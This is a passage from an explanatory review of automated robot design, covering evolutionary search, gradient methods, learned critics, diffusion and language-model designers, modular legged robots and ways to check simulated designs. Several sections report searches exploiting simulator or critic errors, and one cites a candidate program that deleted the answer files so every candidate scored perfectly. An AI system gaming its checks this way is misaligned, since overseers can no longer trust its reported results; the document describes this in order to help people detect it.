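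This comparison favours co-design, because a real arm must usually reach many targets with the same links. But it is also a weak test, since people had already chosen the arm's form and the search could change only two lengths. The climbing robots in Evolution Gym suggest that a search helps more when nobody knows what a good body looks like.

Changing the body during training may also lead to a better controller. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies on their three-by-three grid and trained a controller from scratch ten times for each. For two of the five, no attempt came near the score that the same body had reached through co-evolution. The co-evolved controllers had worked in a series of different bodies, which may have kept them from getting stuck. If so, training every controller from scratch, as Gupta and colleagues did, can produce worse controllers. But Mertan and Cheney picked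 these bodies from 300 co-evolution runs and made only ten attempts per body at training from scratch, and they present the result as preliminary.

### What nobody has tested on real robots

Gupta, Bhatia, Cheney, Mertan, Song, Zhang and their colleagues scored all these robots in simulators and report building none of them. On real hardware, a search through 750 Evolution Gym bodies would take almost 90 days of nonstop trials for the training alone.

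It is therefore unknown whether the bodies that did best in simulation would also do best when built. Gupta and colleagues note that they used standard simulation settings, which other teams have used in successful transfers to real robots. That is some reassurance about controllers, but bodies are harder to transfer. Their robots also received the exact position of the box, which a real robot would have to work out from camera images, and the score did not depend on where a motor or battery would fit. Evolution Gym's robots are even further from anything that could be built, because they are two-dimensional and cannot fall sideways.

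Simulator errors may also explain some of the fast learning. A stable body that needs little energy might still be easy to control on a real floor, but a body that learned quickly because the simulated ground had too much grip would lose its advantage. None of these experiments measured learning speed on real hardware, where fast learning would be most valuable because every trial takes time and wears out parts.

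## Robots designed by gradients, generative models and language models

An evolutionary algorithm has to run a mutated body to find out whether the mutation helped, so most of its trials test mutations that don't help. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) turned a random block of soft material into a walking robot in only ten trials. This took 26 seconds on a laptop, according to the University of Vermont, where some of the team worked. The team used a differentiable simulator, which calculates both how fast a body moves and how a small change to each part would alter that speed.

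### One update step

The simulated robot starts as a flat block 20 centimetres long and 14 centimetres tall, made of up to 2,816 particles. The program places 64 round voids and 64 round patches of muscle in it at random. All the muscle swells and shrinks in one fixed rhythm, about six times a second, so there is no controller to train. The search adjusts 320 numbers, which set the positions of the voids and muscle patches and the sizes of the voids.

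Each trial starts with a forward pass, in which the simulator runs the robot for about a second and measures its average speed. In the backward pass, the simulator works back through the same time steps, using the chain rule from calculus to calculate how each particle affected the speed. The result is the gradient, a list with one slope for each adjustable number. Each slope shows how the speed would change if that number increased slightly. Without the backward pass, the program would need 320 extra simulations to measure the slopes one at a time.

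Each void thins the part of the body it covers. A particle at distance d from the centre of a void with radius r has a mass of (d/r)² kilograms, so the mass falls from one kilogram at the edge to almost nothing near the centre. The program deletes particles lighter than 0.1 kilograms.

In an invented example, a void has a radius of 1 centimetre. One particle lies 0.6 centimetres behind its centre and another 0.6 centimetres in front, so each has a mass of 0.36 kilograms. The backward pass calculates that an extra kilogram at the rear particle would lower the robot's speed by 0.5 centimetres a second, while an extra kilogram at the front one would raise it by the same amount. If the void moves back by 0.1 centimetres, the rear particle's mass falls to 0.25 kilograms and the front one's rises to 0.49. The speed rises by 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.13, or 0.12 centimetres a second. Resizing the void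 would change both masses equally, so the speed would stay the same. The program therefore moves this void back without resizing it. It makes such changes to all the voids and muscle patches at once, then simulates the new body.

The first random body only bounced in place. After nine updates it walked at 0.5 body lengths a second. Over 100 runs from different starting bodies, the average final speed was 0.45. The average fell to 0.31 when the muscle had to stay where it began, and to 0.08 when the shape was fixed.

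Nearly all the bodies had legs that slanted backward, with muscle along the front edge, although legs were not part of the score. *Computational synthesis of locomotive soft robots by topology optimization* describes another gradient-based method that produced an inflatable robot with a front leg and a back leg, so the legs are probably not a quirk of one program. Hod Lipson, who built the GOLEM robots, said in the Scientific American article *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs* that it was impressive to get something functional from a random form in so few iterations.

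The team's comparison with evolution is less convincing. Evolutionary algorithms usually start with more than ten random designs, so Matthews and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm limited to ten would amount to random guessing, and ten random bodies hardly moved. But nobody would run an evolutionary algorithm with so few designs. The gradient method also finds only the nearest good design, a weakness that a test limited to ten designs does not reveal.

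### The moulded robot and its holes

The team built the winner of the first run as a silicone robot 5 centimetres wide, a quarter of its simulated size. They cast it in two halves in 3D-printed moulds, sealed the halves together, and connected the hollow muscles to a valve that pumped air in twice a second. They coated the robot and the floor with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator. The seam between the halves made the robot curve slightly, so rails on either side kept it straight.

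In one-minute trials, this robot moved significantly farther on average than a silicone copy of the random body the search started from. Popular Science, in *AI design for a ‘walking’ robot is a squishy purple glob*, reports that it moved half a body length per second in physical tests, but Matthews and colleagues' text gives that speed for the simulated robot and gives none for the physical one.

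The two speeds were unlikely to match, because the real muscles beat a third as often as the simulated ones and the simulator's gravity was only a little over half the Earth's. If the silicone robot had covered the same fraction of its length with every beat as the simulated one, it would have moved at about 0.16 body lengths a second. The experiment shows that the design walks, but it is a poor test of the simulator's accuracy. Outperforming a random lump is also a low standard, and the team did not report building a hand-drawn body with three legs for comparison.

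The finished robot is full of holes. "We don't really know what these holes do," said Sam Kriegman, a member of the team, in the University of Vermont's announcement. He added that without them the robot walks less well or not at all. The team suspects the holes save weight and help the legs bend.

The encoding partly explains why the body has holes. People put 64 voids in it at the start and let the search move, shrink or merge them. If a hole made no difference to the robot's speed, its gradient was zero and the search left it open. The holes that do affect speed may do so only because the rest of the body developed around them. In that case, filling them in would make this robot walk worse, even if a solid robot could walk equally well.

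### What a gradient cannot do

A gradient is useful only if a small change in the design makes a small change in the score, so Matthews and colleagues gave their voids soft edges. With a sharp edge, each particle would be either present or absent, and moving the void very slightly would usually change nothing. They also tried adjusting every particle directly, without voids, but no body changed shape in 25 runs of 50 trials each.

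Contact causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot's leg ends a millimetre above the floor. Making it a tenth of a millimetre longer has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives no indication that a leg 2 millimetres longer would push the robot forward. A random mutation could produce the longer leg by chance.

A gradient also cannot add a motor, because the number of motors cannot change gradually from four to five. Matthews and colleagues' program could carve legs out of a soft block by thinning the material between them, but motors, batteries and wheels can only be added whole.

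The review *Bio-Inspired Optimization in Soft Robot Design* treats gradients as a complement to evolutionary methods. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) combined the two, using mutation to change the bodies and gradients to train the controllers. Their robots were flat lattices of masses and springs. Some of the springs acted as motors, and some robots could have hundreds of independent motors. In each generation, 10,000 parents produced 10,000 children. The program trained a neural network for every child with 35 gradient steps, then kept the best 10,000 of the 20,000 robots. Over 1,000 generations it tried about 10 million designs, while the largest earlier search they list tried at most 600,000.

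The bodies also became easier to train. In later generations, the score changed more smoothly with small changes to a controller's weights, which helped gradient descent find improvements. This resembles the Baldwin effect that Gupta and colleagues reported. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a limit of 35 steps favours bodies that learn quickly.

Strgar and colleagues filtered the designs for ease of manufacture and built one. It has 3D-printed masses and four powered springs made of a metal alloy that changes length when heated and cooled. They report that it kept its simulated behaviour. It is much simpler than many of the robots in the search, so its success is weak evidence of how well the complicated ones would transfer from simulation to reality.

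### One controller for many bodies

Training 10 million separate controllers is wasteful if many of the bodies are similar. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025), Luke Strgar and Sam Kriegman instead trained one controller in advance to drive many different bodies. A mutated body can then move reasonably well immediately, which removes one cause of premature convergence. But sharing a controller also made the bodies in the population become alike, a problem they call diversity collapse. They solved it by training the controller a little more in every generation. They hope that a controller that can drive so many simulated bodies will work better on a real one, but this is untested.

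Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECo-MoE* that a single shared controller leads to overly cautious bodies and movements. They divided their controller into four smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets each expert's weight according to the robot's genotype. If two experts with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would turn a joint by 20° and 40°, the joint turns by 25°. This division lets one expert change to suit a new kind of body without spoiling what the others have learned.

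They tested this on simulated robots with bones inside soft tissue and compared it with an undivided controller that had slightly more weights in total. The experts did significantly better at walking upright and at crossing potholes. On flat ground there was no significant difference, because both searches produced snakelike bodies that were easy to control. The two methods explored a similar range of bodies, so the experts' advantage probably came from controlling those bodies better.

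The same system lets people steer the search toward a familiar form. They draw a body, train one expert on it, freeze that expert, and multiply each new robot's score by the square of the weight the gate assigns to the expert. If that weight is 0.5, the robot keeps only a quarter of its score.

A shared network can also evaluate body designs. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the robot will collect from its current state. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) also gave the critic a description of the robot's body. They trained it on randomly altered versions of up to 50 legged robots, then froze it and used its gradient to improve new designs. Training for a single robot took 7 to 9 hours, but after that each new design took a minute or two. The search could adjust hundreds of properties, such as masses, foot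 sizes and motor limits, but it could not add or remove a joint.

Most of these searches started from a randomly distorted version of an existing robot and penalized designs that strayed far from the undistorted original. On the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, the simulated reward rose by 20.6 points. But when Bohlinger and Peters switched off the critic's gradient and let the penalty pull the design back toward the original, the reward still rose by 19.6 points. Results for a humanoid and a six-legged robot were similar. Most of the improvement therefore came from returning to the engineers' design, which the search had been given. When the search started from that design, it raised the reward by only 2 to 3%.

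The critic improved the design more when the reference design was poor. With a distorted Go2 as both the starting point and the reference, the average reward rose from 27.6 to 37.2, compared with about 41 for the engineers' version. Bohlinger and Peters built none of the new bodies, but they ran the shared controller on three real robots with unmodified bodies.

### From a demonstrated motion to a complete robot

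*Transformer Transformer* (Ha, Liu and Song, 2026) describes a program that designs a robot for a task without starting from an existing robot. A person performs the task with a handheld gripper, which records where the robot's hand must be at each moment. The user also supplies a reward formula, which might favour accurate tracking, low joint speeds or a small robot. The program returns a complete design, including the links, joints, motors and where each arm is mounted.

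The program is a diffusion model, the kind of network the Princeton group used for radio chips. It represents a robot as a list of tokens. Each token holds the numbers for one link, joint or motor, or for that part's state at one moment.

1. It fills the tokens with random noise, except for those that describe the demonstrated motion.
2. It removes the noise gradually, so that a robot and a prediction of its movement take shape together.
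3. It calculates the reward from the predicted movement. In one version of the method, it also uses the gradient of that reward at each step to push the design toward a higher score.
4. It does this for many candidates in parallel and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

The model learns how robots move, not what makes a robot good, so it can work with a reward formula that wasn't used in training. *Bridging Body and Brain* also links body and movement in one model, but it uses a compact code as input to both the network that generates the body and the network that controls it.

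Ha and colleagues compared their model with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm, in simulation. The model produced better designs in less time for fixed arms and for a two-armed robot on wheels. It could generate and evaluate 128 candidates much faster than CMA-ES could simulate five. Its reward predictions were less accurate for four-legged robots, which can fall over. The timings leave out the time spent preparing the model, which for the four-legged robots included training 128 controllers by reinforcement learning.

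The team then built one of its designs, a new version of the low-cost, two-armed robot ALOHA. Its task was to unfold a cloth by flinging it, and the model had not been given the cloth's weight or the air resistance.

| Measured on the real robot | Original ALOHA | Optimised ALOHA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following the motion (cm) | 13.0 | 3.5 | 73% |
| Peak joint speed (radians per second) | 2.57 | 1.82 | about 30% |

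The new arms have different link lengths and hang upside down behind the workspace, so they swing the cloth underarm instead of flinging it overhead.

These are large improvements on real hardware, but the baseline, ALOHA, was designed by people for fine two-handed work, so a machine optimised for flinging cloth ought to fling it better. The test does not show how the new arms perform at ALOHA's usual tasks. Ha and colleagues also did not build a design from CMA-ES or from an engineer asked for a cloth-flinging robot, so the hardware result supports redesigning the arms but not choosing this method over others.

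The model cannot go beyond its training examples. If they include only four-legged robots, it will not produce one with six legs, and it will not make a link longer than any in the examples. Ha and colleagues consider this both a safeguard and a limitation.

### Language models that propose bodies and rewards

A robot's description and its reward formula can both be written as text, so a language model can edit them. *RoboMorph* (2024) describes using a language model to evolve robot bodies. RoboMoRe (2025) and Debate2Create (2026) propose both a body and the reward for training its controller. In Debate2Create, several language-model agents debate each proposal before a simulator tests it.

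*LACE-CRAFT*, from October 2026, divides the work among four roles played by the same language model. The first examines video frames and measurements of the best robot so far and suggests what is going wrong. The second drafts changes to the body, and the third drafts a new reward as computer code. The second and third then criticise each other's drafts and revise their own. The fourth combines the results into six pairs of body and reward.

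Reinforcement learning then trains all six new robots, each starting with a copy of the current best robot's controller. As a control, the current best robot also gets more training with its old body and reward, so a new body has to beat what the old one could achieve with the same extra training. The robot with the highest score goes into the next round. The score is fixed, so the language model cannot edit it, and it adds up the robot's distance from its starting point over every step of the trial.

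| Simulated robot | Original body and hand-written reward | Debate2Create | LACE-CRAFT | LACE-CRAFT without inherited controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 27,363 | 33,045 | 63,397 | 54,806 |
| HalfCheetah | 18,344 | 20,072 | 27,456 | 25,147 |
| Hopper | 4,378 | 6,195 | 7,126 | 6,600 |
| Swimmer | 898 | 6,637 | 9,733 | 4,279 |
| Walker2D | 10,114 | 17,362 | 18,467 | 10,919 |

LACE-CRAFT beat Debate2Create by 6% to 92%. The only baseline without a language model was the original robot. LACE-CRAFT scored 1.5 to 2.3 times as high as that robot on four tasks and almost 11 times as high on the fifth. But the original robot was trained once, while LACE-CRAFT's winner could build on several rounds of training. On the Ant, for example, the score rose from 54,646 to 64,253 in two rounds that changed neither the body nor the reward.

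The language model's contribution is therefore hard to judge. LACE-CRAFT did worse than Debate2Create on Swimmer and Walker2D when it had no inherited controllers, and also when the roles could not see replays of the robot's behaviour. Some of this could be luck, since the paper measures how much a finished robot's score varies between trials but not how much the results vary between searches. To find out whether the language model proposes better bodies than random mutation, researchers would need to give an ordinary evolutionary algorithm the same budget of 30 new designs and the same training and inherited controllers.

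The LACE-CRAFT team built a four-legged robot, though not one of the five in the table. Software generated its shape from a picture, divided it into links and cut cavities for the motors. People designed the fastenings and left off the head and tail to make printing easier. The robot walked indoors, but the team did not measure how closely its performance matched the simulation. Thin connections tended to break because nobody had simulated the strength of the parts.

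### Whether faster search brings more exploits

The simulator error in a winning design grows with the number of designs tested, so a gradient search that tests only ten might seem safe. But the gradient of the score includes the gradient of the error:

slope of score = slope of merit + slope of error

Suppose the slopes of merit and error are equally steep but point in unrelated directions. With hundreds of adjustable numbers, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a small step along the combined slope raises merit and error by equal amounts. Half the gain is then error, the same share as in the earlier example with 10,000 random designs. This happens after a single step, so a gradient search is not more trustworthy just because it uses fewer trials.

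A learned critic adds its own errors to those of the simulator it was trained in. To measure what happens when a search exploits the critic's errors, Bohlinger and Peters ran their method for 50 steps with and without the penalty for moving away from the reference design, then tested the resulting bodies in the full simulator. The critic's predictions are on a different scale from the simulator's rewards, so only the direction of change can be compared.

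| Robot | Penalty | Critic's prediction, start to end | Reward in the simulator, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | Yes | 2.4 to 5.8 | 27.6 to 41.8 |
| Unitree Go2 | No | 2.4 to 6.2 | 27.6 to 8.7 |
| MIT Humanoid | Yes | 2.3 to 5.4 | 0.2 to 31.4 |
| MIT Humanoid | No | 2.3 to 5.6 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Six-legged robot | Yes | 0.6 to 5.2 | 2.3 to 20.0 |
| Six-legged robot | No | 0.6 to 5.5 | 2.3 to 2.8 |

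Without the penalty, the search produced bodies for which the critic predicted higher values but which performed far worse. The Go2 lost two thirds of its reward while its predicted value more than doubled. The critic was fairly reliable on randomly chosen bodies, where its predictions fell along with the rewards as the distortions grew. But the search had found combinations of changes that the critic overrated, much as Sims's swimmers found movements that his simulator modelled incorrectly.

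Bohlinger and Peters also looked for a warning sign of unreliable designs. Their critic makes three separate predictions, which often disagreed more as the designs became unreliable. But all three outputs were trained on the same data and sometimes agreed about a body that failed completely, so disagreement could not replace the penalty.

Keeping a search near familiar designs reduces exploits, but it also rules out the unfamiliar bodies that are a main reason for using a search. Even among familiar designs, the reason for an improvement can be unclear. Bohlinger and Peters' method made several tall humanoids shorter and wider. This seems to make them more stable, but it may also bring them closer to the average humanoid in the training set, which the critic evaluates most reliably.

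However, the rebuilt ALOHA followed its motion much better on a real table, so any errors in the model did not ruin that design. Fully simulating the winning design can also catch errors in a learned model's evaluations, as it does for K-TRAIL's chip layouts, but it cannot catch errors in the simulator itself.

When a language model writes the reward, the reward may be misspecified. *LACE-CRAFT* limits the damage by using a fixed distance score to choose the winner. A robot trained on a bad reward will usually travel less far and lose the round, so the published results do not show how often the model wrote one. Robots can still exploit the fixed score, because it depends on the same simulated physics as the training. The Swimmer's elevenfold improvement is worth checking for this, since Krcah's tenfold jump came from toppling poles. The original Swimmer may simply have been poor, which would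 also explain why Debate2Create improved it sevenfold. But both systems used the same benchmark and distance score, so they could share a fault. Running the winning body in a different simulator would be a better check.

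## Legged modular robots that ran outdoors

Nearly all the limbed robots in the searches described so far were only simulated. Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University built some of theirs and ran them over sand, mud and gravel. The group calls them legged metamachines because each one is a robot made of smaller robots. *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search arranged these smaller robots, or modules, into bodies. An earlier version was posted in May 2025 as *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final one in March 2026.

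### One module and its combinations

A module is about half a metre long and consists of two rigid links that meet at a sphere. The sphere holds a battery, a motion sensor, a small computer and one motor, which turns the links about a single axis.

A single module can roll at 0.46 metres a second, turn at 55 degrees a second and jump 37 centimetres. Reinforcement learning produced the controllers for rolling and turning, but jumping needed no learning. Yu and colleagues call it trivial for a module of this shape, and outdoors they moved the motor to random angles. Much of the robots' agility therefore comes from the module, which people designed.

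Every module has 18 docks where another can attach, in any of three orientations. That gives 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 ways to join two modules, of which 144 are impossible because the links would collide. The modules are identical, so swapping them gives the same robot, and the remaining 828 ways contain most robots twice. The exceptions are 42 pairings that use the same dock on both modules and so appear only once. The number of different two-module robots is

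(828 + 42) / 2 = 435

The team could only estimate the number for larger robots, because collisions and symmetries become hard to count. Its formula for N modules, 864^(N−1)/N, gives about 10¹¹ when N is 5.

### A search that was not evolution

The search works as follows.

1. Describe: write each connection as four whole numbers, for the parent module, the dock on the parent, the dock on the new module and the orientation. A five-module body takes 16 numbers.
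2. Compress: use a neural network, trained beforehand on 500,000 random bodies, to squeeze this description into a code of eight numbers. A second network turns any such code back into a body.
3. Pose: try random starting poses with a simple fixed motion, and keep the one that moves fastest without falling.
4. Train: give the body a new controller and train it by reinforcement learning for 400,000 time steps, or about five and a half simulated hours.
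5. Score: average the reward over the last tenth of the training episodes.
6. Choose the next code by Bayesian optimisation, and repeat from step 3.

Bayesian optimisation suits problems in which only a few tests are practical. It fits a statistical model to the bodies tested so far, then uses the model to predict a score for each untested code, with a margin of uncertainty. In an invented example, the predictions are 0.60 ± 0.02 for code A and 0.50 ± 0.20 for code B. One common rule is to test the code whose range has the higher upper end, which here is B (0.70 against 0.62), because it could be much better than A despite its lower predicted score.

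The method in the published paper has no breeding or mutation. Northwestern University's announcement, *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), instead describes an evolutionary algorithm that "bred" new designs by combining or mutating old ones. Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* (2026) and Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* repeat this account. The difference matters little for trust, because either method can favor designs that exploit errors in the simulator. But Kriegman also says in the announcement that these are the first robots to go outdoors after evolving inside a computer, which is true only if "evolving" can mean any automated search.

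To test whether the eight-number code helped, the team ran the search six times with it and six times directly on the 16 connection numbers. On average, the code led to significantly better designs. But it failed to reproduce a four-legged robot that people had designed. When the team fed that robot in, the body that came back had a longer spine, front legs too far back and only one hind leg. The team could not find any eight numbers that produced the original.

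### What the reward asked for

The main part of the walking reward depends on the forward speed v, in metres a second:

exp(−(0.6 − v)² / 0.15)

This equals 1 at a speed of 0.6 metres a second and falls to 0.55 at 0.3 or 0.9. The search therefore favoured bodies that could hold a steady 0.6, and faster bodies scored lower.

A second term rewards walking straight, and a robot that stands still earns its full value. With the starting weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for straightness, a motionless robot scores 0.27 out of a possible 1 without risk. Yu and colleagues found that bodies could get stuck standing still, so they kept the straightness weight low for the first half of training, until a body had learned to walk, and then doubled it.

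Other rules discouraged the sort of twitching that gave Sims's swimmers free energy. The program smoothed the commands, kept each joint within about 69° of its resting angle, penalised joints that turned too fast, and capped each simulated motor's torque at what the real motor could produce at that speed.

### The robots that the team built

The team built three designs from the search, with three, four and five modules, and the hand-designed quadruped, with one module for a torso and four for legs. The three-module design ranked at the 95th percentile, so the university is not quite right to call all three searched designs the best that the search found. The team chose it partly because it was a convenient subset of the quadruped. It came from runs with extra rules, "inspired by legged animals", that favoured tall bodies with paired legs, while the other two came from runs without those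 rules.

A module may act as a leg, a spine or a tail, depending on the body. The university compares the robots' gaits to those of undulating seals, bounding lizards and springing kangaroos. Each robot also learned to jump while turning and to get up after a fall.

| Robot | Who arranged the modules | Torso height that jump training aimed for (m) | Time allowed for getting up (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
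| Three modules | Search, with paired legs required | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Four modules | Search | 0.8 | 5 |
| Five modules | Search | 0.7 | 3 |
| Quadruped, five modules | People | 0.6 | 3 |

These figures are settings rather than measurements, but they suggest what the team expected from each body. When someone used a wooden plank to flip the three robots whose designs came from the search, all three twisted themselves upright and kept walking.

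The real robots also ranked in the same order by speed as the simulator had predicted. This is encouraging, because GOLEM's three machines did not, but a handful of robots is a small sample.

### From a flat simulated floor to sand and mud

The walking controllers trained only on flat ground. Without further training, they drove the real robots across sand, mud, grass, tree roots, fallen leaves, mulch, gravel, bricks and concrete. The robots have no cameras and rely on sensors inside the modules to measure tilt, rotation and joint movement.

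The team relied on domain randomisation for this transfer, and used it in two stages for whole robots:

| Quantity varied in simulation | Single modules | Whole robots, first stage | Whole robots, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Total mass, compared with the design | 70% to 130% | 90% to 110% | 80% to 120% |
| Length of each link (m) | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.28 |
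| Mass of each motor (kg) | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.6 |

The program also varied the position of the motor, the joint's damping and inertia, and how hard the motor pulled toward its target angle. It added noise to the sensor readings and commands. Half of the time, at random, a simulated module carried out the previous command instead of the current one, which imitated a delay of a twentieth of a second.

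Yu and colleagues began with the narrower variation in mass and a floor with more grip because the robots tended to stand still in harsher conditions. They moved to the second stage only after the search had picked the bodies. So the search seems to have compared bodies on a floor with plenty of grip, and only the controllers of the chosen bodies had to handle slippery ground. A body that needed grip could have won, as GOLEM's pusher did. The outdoor runs suggest that these three bodies did not depend much on grip, but some of the rejected bodies might have done better on mud.

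The controller ran on a single real module "without further training", but the team did adjust the module's two motor settings. In simulation, stiffness ranged from 4 to 8 and damping from 0.1 to 0.3. On the real module, the team used 12 and 0.4, both above the ranges used in training.

The robots were less independent than their description implies, because their controllers ran on a separate computer. Every module carries a computer that could run a controller, but the team used the separate one for convenience. It exchanged sensor readings and commands with the modules over Wi-Fi, a link that the simulated delay was meant to imitate. The modules did not communicate with one another.

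On soft and uneven ground, a single module sometimes stopped in a position from which it couldn't start rolling, a problem that tests on a flat floor could not have revealed. The team programmed it to try random joint angles until it got moving. The narrator of the team's video, which Tech Briefs transcribes, says the larger robots can only march forward, don't know where they are going and are not yet useful.

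### Cutting off legs

The university's announcement says that a robotic dog with a broken leg is "basically useless", while a metamachine keeps going. The team studied damage on the hand-designed quadruped, not on the searched bodies, so these experiments test the modules and the controller but cannot show whether a search finds bodies that tolerate damage well.

Yu and colleagues first trained separate controllers for seven cases: the intact quadruped, the quadruped without each of its four legs in turn, the quadruped without its hind legs, and one module alone. They recorded about 360 million time steps of movement from these controllers, then trained a single network to imitate all seven. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models. It predicts the next command from the last three seconds of readings and commands from all five modules.

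Some training examples combined recordings, such as those of a four-module body and one loose module, or of five loose modules. The same network can therefore drive both what remains of the robot and the pieces that have come off, which roll away by themselves. A leg that comes off an ordinary robot cannot move by itself, because it has no battery of its own.

On the intact quadruped, the new controller reached 105.3% of the original controller's speed, a difference that was not statistically significant. Learning to handle damage had not made the healthy robot slower. The team then ran several kinds of damage in simulation that the network had not met in training:

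| Damage | How it differed from training | New controller compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| One leg, both hind legs or all four legs cut off | The cut left a stump of random length, while training had removed whole modules | Better in most cases |
| Two diagonally opposite legs, or any three legs, cut off | Training had included no such combination | Almost always better |
| One or two motors dead but still attached | Training had included no dead motors | Almost always better |

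For each combination of missing legs, the team tried ten sets of cuts and simulated each set five times, for five seconds each time. These are fair tests of unfamiliar damage, but the baseline is weak because the original controller was trained only with all the robot's legs attached.

The claim about robotic dogs was already doubtful when the university made it. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents one controller that ran four commercial robots from Unitree, adapting to each within seconds although it had not been trained on any of them. With one knee locked, a four-legged robot first tipped forward, then shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and could walk after two or three seconds. The controller had not been trained on three-legged robots. A locked knee is milder damage than a missing leg, since the leg's weight stays in place and the robot may still lean on it. But a conventional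 robot can lose the use of a leg and keep walking if its controller has learned to adapt. The metamachine depends on the same kind of learning, although unlike a conventional robot, it can be cut in two and have both halves move away.

### Are four legs a habit?

Yu and colleagues suggest that engineers build two-legged and four-legged robots because they copy themselves and their pets. Their best evidence is that all 12 runs of the search found a body that scored higher than the hand-designed quadruped. Six of those runs did not use the eight-number code, so they could have produced that quadruped itself.

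The comparison is uneven, though, because each run's winner was the best of many bodies, while the quadruped was a single design. Part of the winner's lead may therefore come from a lucky training run or an error in the simulator. The score was also the simulated reward, which favours a steady 0.6 metres a second and does not measure top speed or how often a robot falls on rough ground. The team could have tested whether engineers are missing better bodies by asking several of them to arrange five modules for this reward, with time to test and revise their designs.

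The quadruped is also a poor model of a robotic dog because it has only five motors. Robots such as ANYmal and Spot usually have twelve powered joints, three in each leg, according to *MoCLORA*, a paper on a modular robot that walks and climbs. With one joint per module, a leg cannot lift its foot and swing it forward independently, so a four-legged layout loses much of its usual advantage. The search showed that four legs are not the best use of five such modules, at least for this reward, but it did not show which body would be best with twelve motors.

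Engineers have another reason to choose four legs. *Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Hardware of a Modular Legged Robot* describes Snapbot, an earlier robot that takes 700 forms, depending on which of three types of leg people attach to its six sockets. It notes that suitable movements are easy to find for some forms, such as symmetric quadrupeds. For most of the history of legged robots, people had to work out the gaits themselves, so a body with an obvious gait was a sensible choice. This reason is weaker now that reinforcement learning can train a controller for almost any arrangement of legs. Yu and colleagues' argument is more convincing as a claim about the future than as an explanation of the past. Their own rule about paired legs, taken from animals, also suggests that symmetry can usefully guide a search.

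The metamachines' target speed of 0.6 metres a second is less than half a normal human walking pace, while commercial robotic dogs easily keep up with a person. The metamachines were not trained to go faster than the target, so their top speed may be higher. In Futurism's *Leaps and Bounds*, Kriegman claims only that they are more athletic than other modular or evolved robots, which is plausible but doesn't compare them with robotic dogs. *MoCLORA* credits conventional machines with great performance on rough ground and obstacles. The metamachines are easier to repair, though, because a person can replace a broken leg with any spare module.

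The search decided how to arrange at most five identical modules, and reinforcement learning supplied the movements. People designed the module and its docks, wrote the reward, and chose which of the best designs to build. The three-module robot is part of a body that a human conceived, although the university says no human engineer would have conceived the resulting bodies. The other two robots are better examples of unfamiliar designs, and they walked outdoors, which very few bodies from any search have done.

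A search can also improve a robot that keeps the conventional four-legged layout. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) optimises the mechanical details of such a robot together with its controller for a particular task, and reports substantial gains on real hardware. It also mentions an earlier project that used Bayesian optimisation to choose the knee springs of an ANYmal. A team that needs one dependable walking robot would probably do better to start with this approach. A free search over bodies makes more sense for a kit of parts that must form many different machines, because nobody can work out a good gait by hand for each of 10¹¹ arrangements.

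## How a machine-designed machine can be checked

Most searches end with a winning design that exists only in a simulator, so someone must decide whether to build it and how far to rely on it. An engineer would start with checks that take minutes and leave those that need a workshop until last. No single check is enough, because each misses errors that another can catch.

### Checks on a simulated design

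Watching a replay exposes most misspecified scores, such as those that rewarded Krcah's toppling poles. Lehman and colleagues describe other cases in which a design scored very well until somebody examined it. An evolved set of lenses performed twice as well as designs that had seemed close to optimal, but one lens was over 20 metres thick. A program meant to repair faulty sorting software made it return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. People should therefore inspect the scoring program as well as the design.

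A small gain in speed from faulty physics can look natural in a replay, but an energy balance may reveal it. If nothing outside the robot pushes it, then

final energy ≤ initial energy + work done by the motors

where energy includes movement, height and stretched springs. Suppose a 2-kilogram robot starts at rest on a flat floor, with no energy in its springs, and reaches 3 metres a second. It now has ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules of kinetic energy. If its motors have done only 6 joules of work, the simulator has created at least 3 joules from nothing.

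Momentum must balance too, since a change in momentum equals force multiplied by time. A 20-tonne aircraft that lands at 60 metres a second and stops in 3 seconds needs an average force of 400,000 newtons, so a log that shows almost no force, as in Feldt's braking experiment, must be wrong. But a design can pass both the energy and momentum checks and still be useless. For example, neither a falling pole nor a foot gripping an unrealistically rough floor creates energy.

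The next check is to run the design again with half the time step. In the earlier model of a twitching limb, this cut the energy gain in one second from about fiftyfold to sevenfold. A score that changes that much depends partly on the calculation.

The team can then test the design in a second simulator, preferably one that calculates contact differently. In the earlier calculation of selection and error, the best of 10,000 designs led the average by 5.4 units, half of which was error. A second simulator with unrelated errors would give that design a lead of about 2.7, its real merit. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the lead would be about 4.1, so the check would remove only half of the error. If both simulators treat legs as rigid or use the same wrong friction value, they will agree on results that the real robot does not reproduce.

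When two simulators disagree about a design, someone still has to find out which one is right. The second simulator also stops being an independent check if the team uses it to pick the best of 1,000 designs, because this favors designs that score well due to its errors too.

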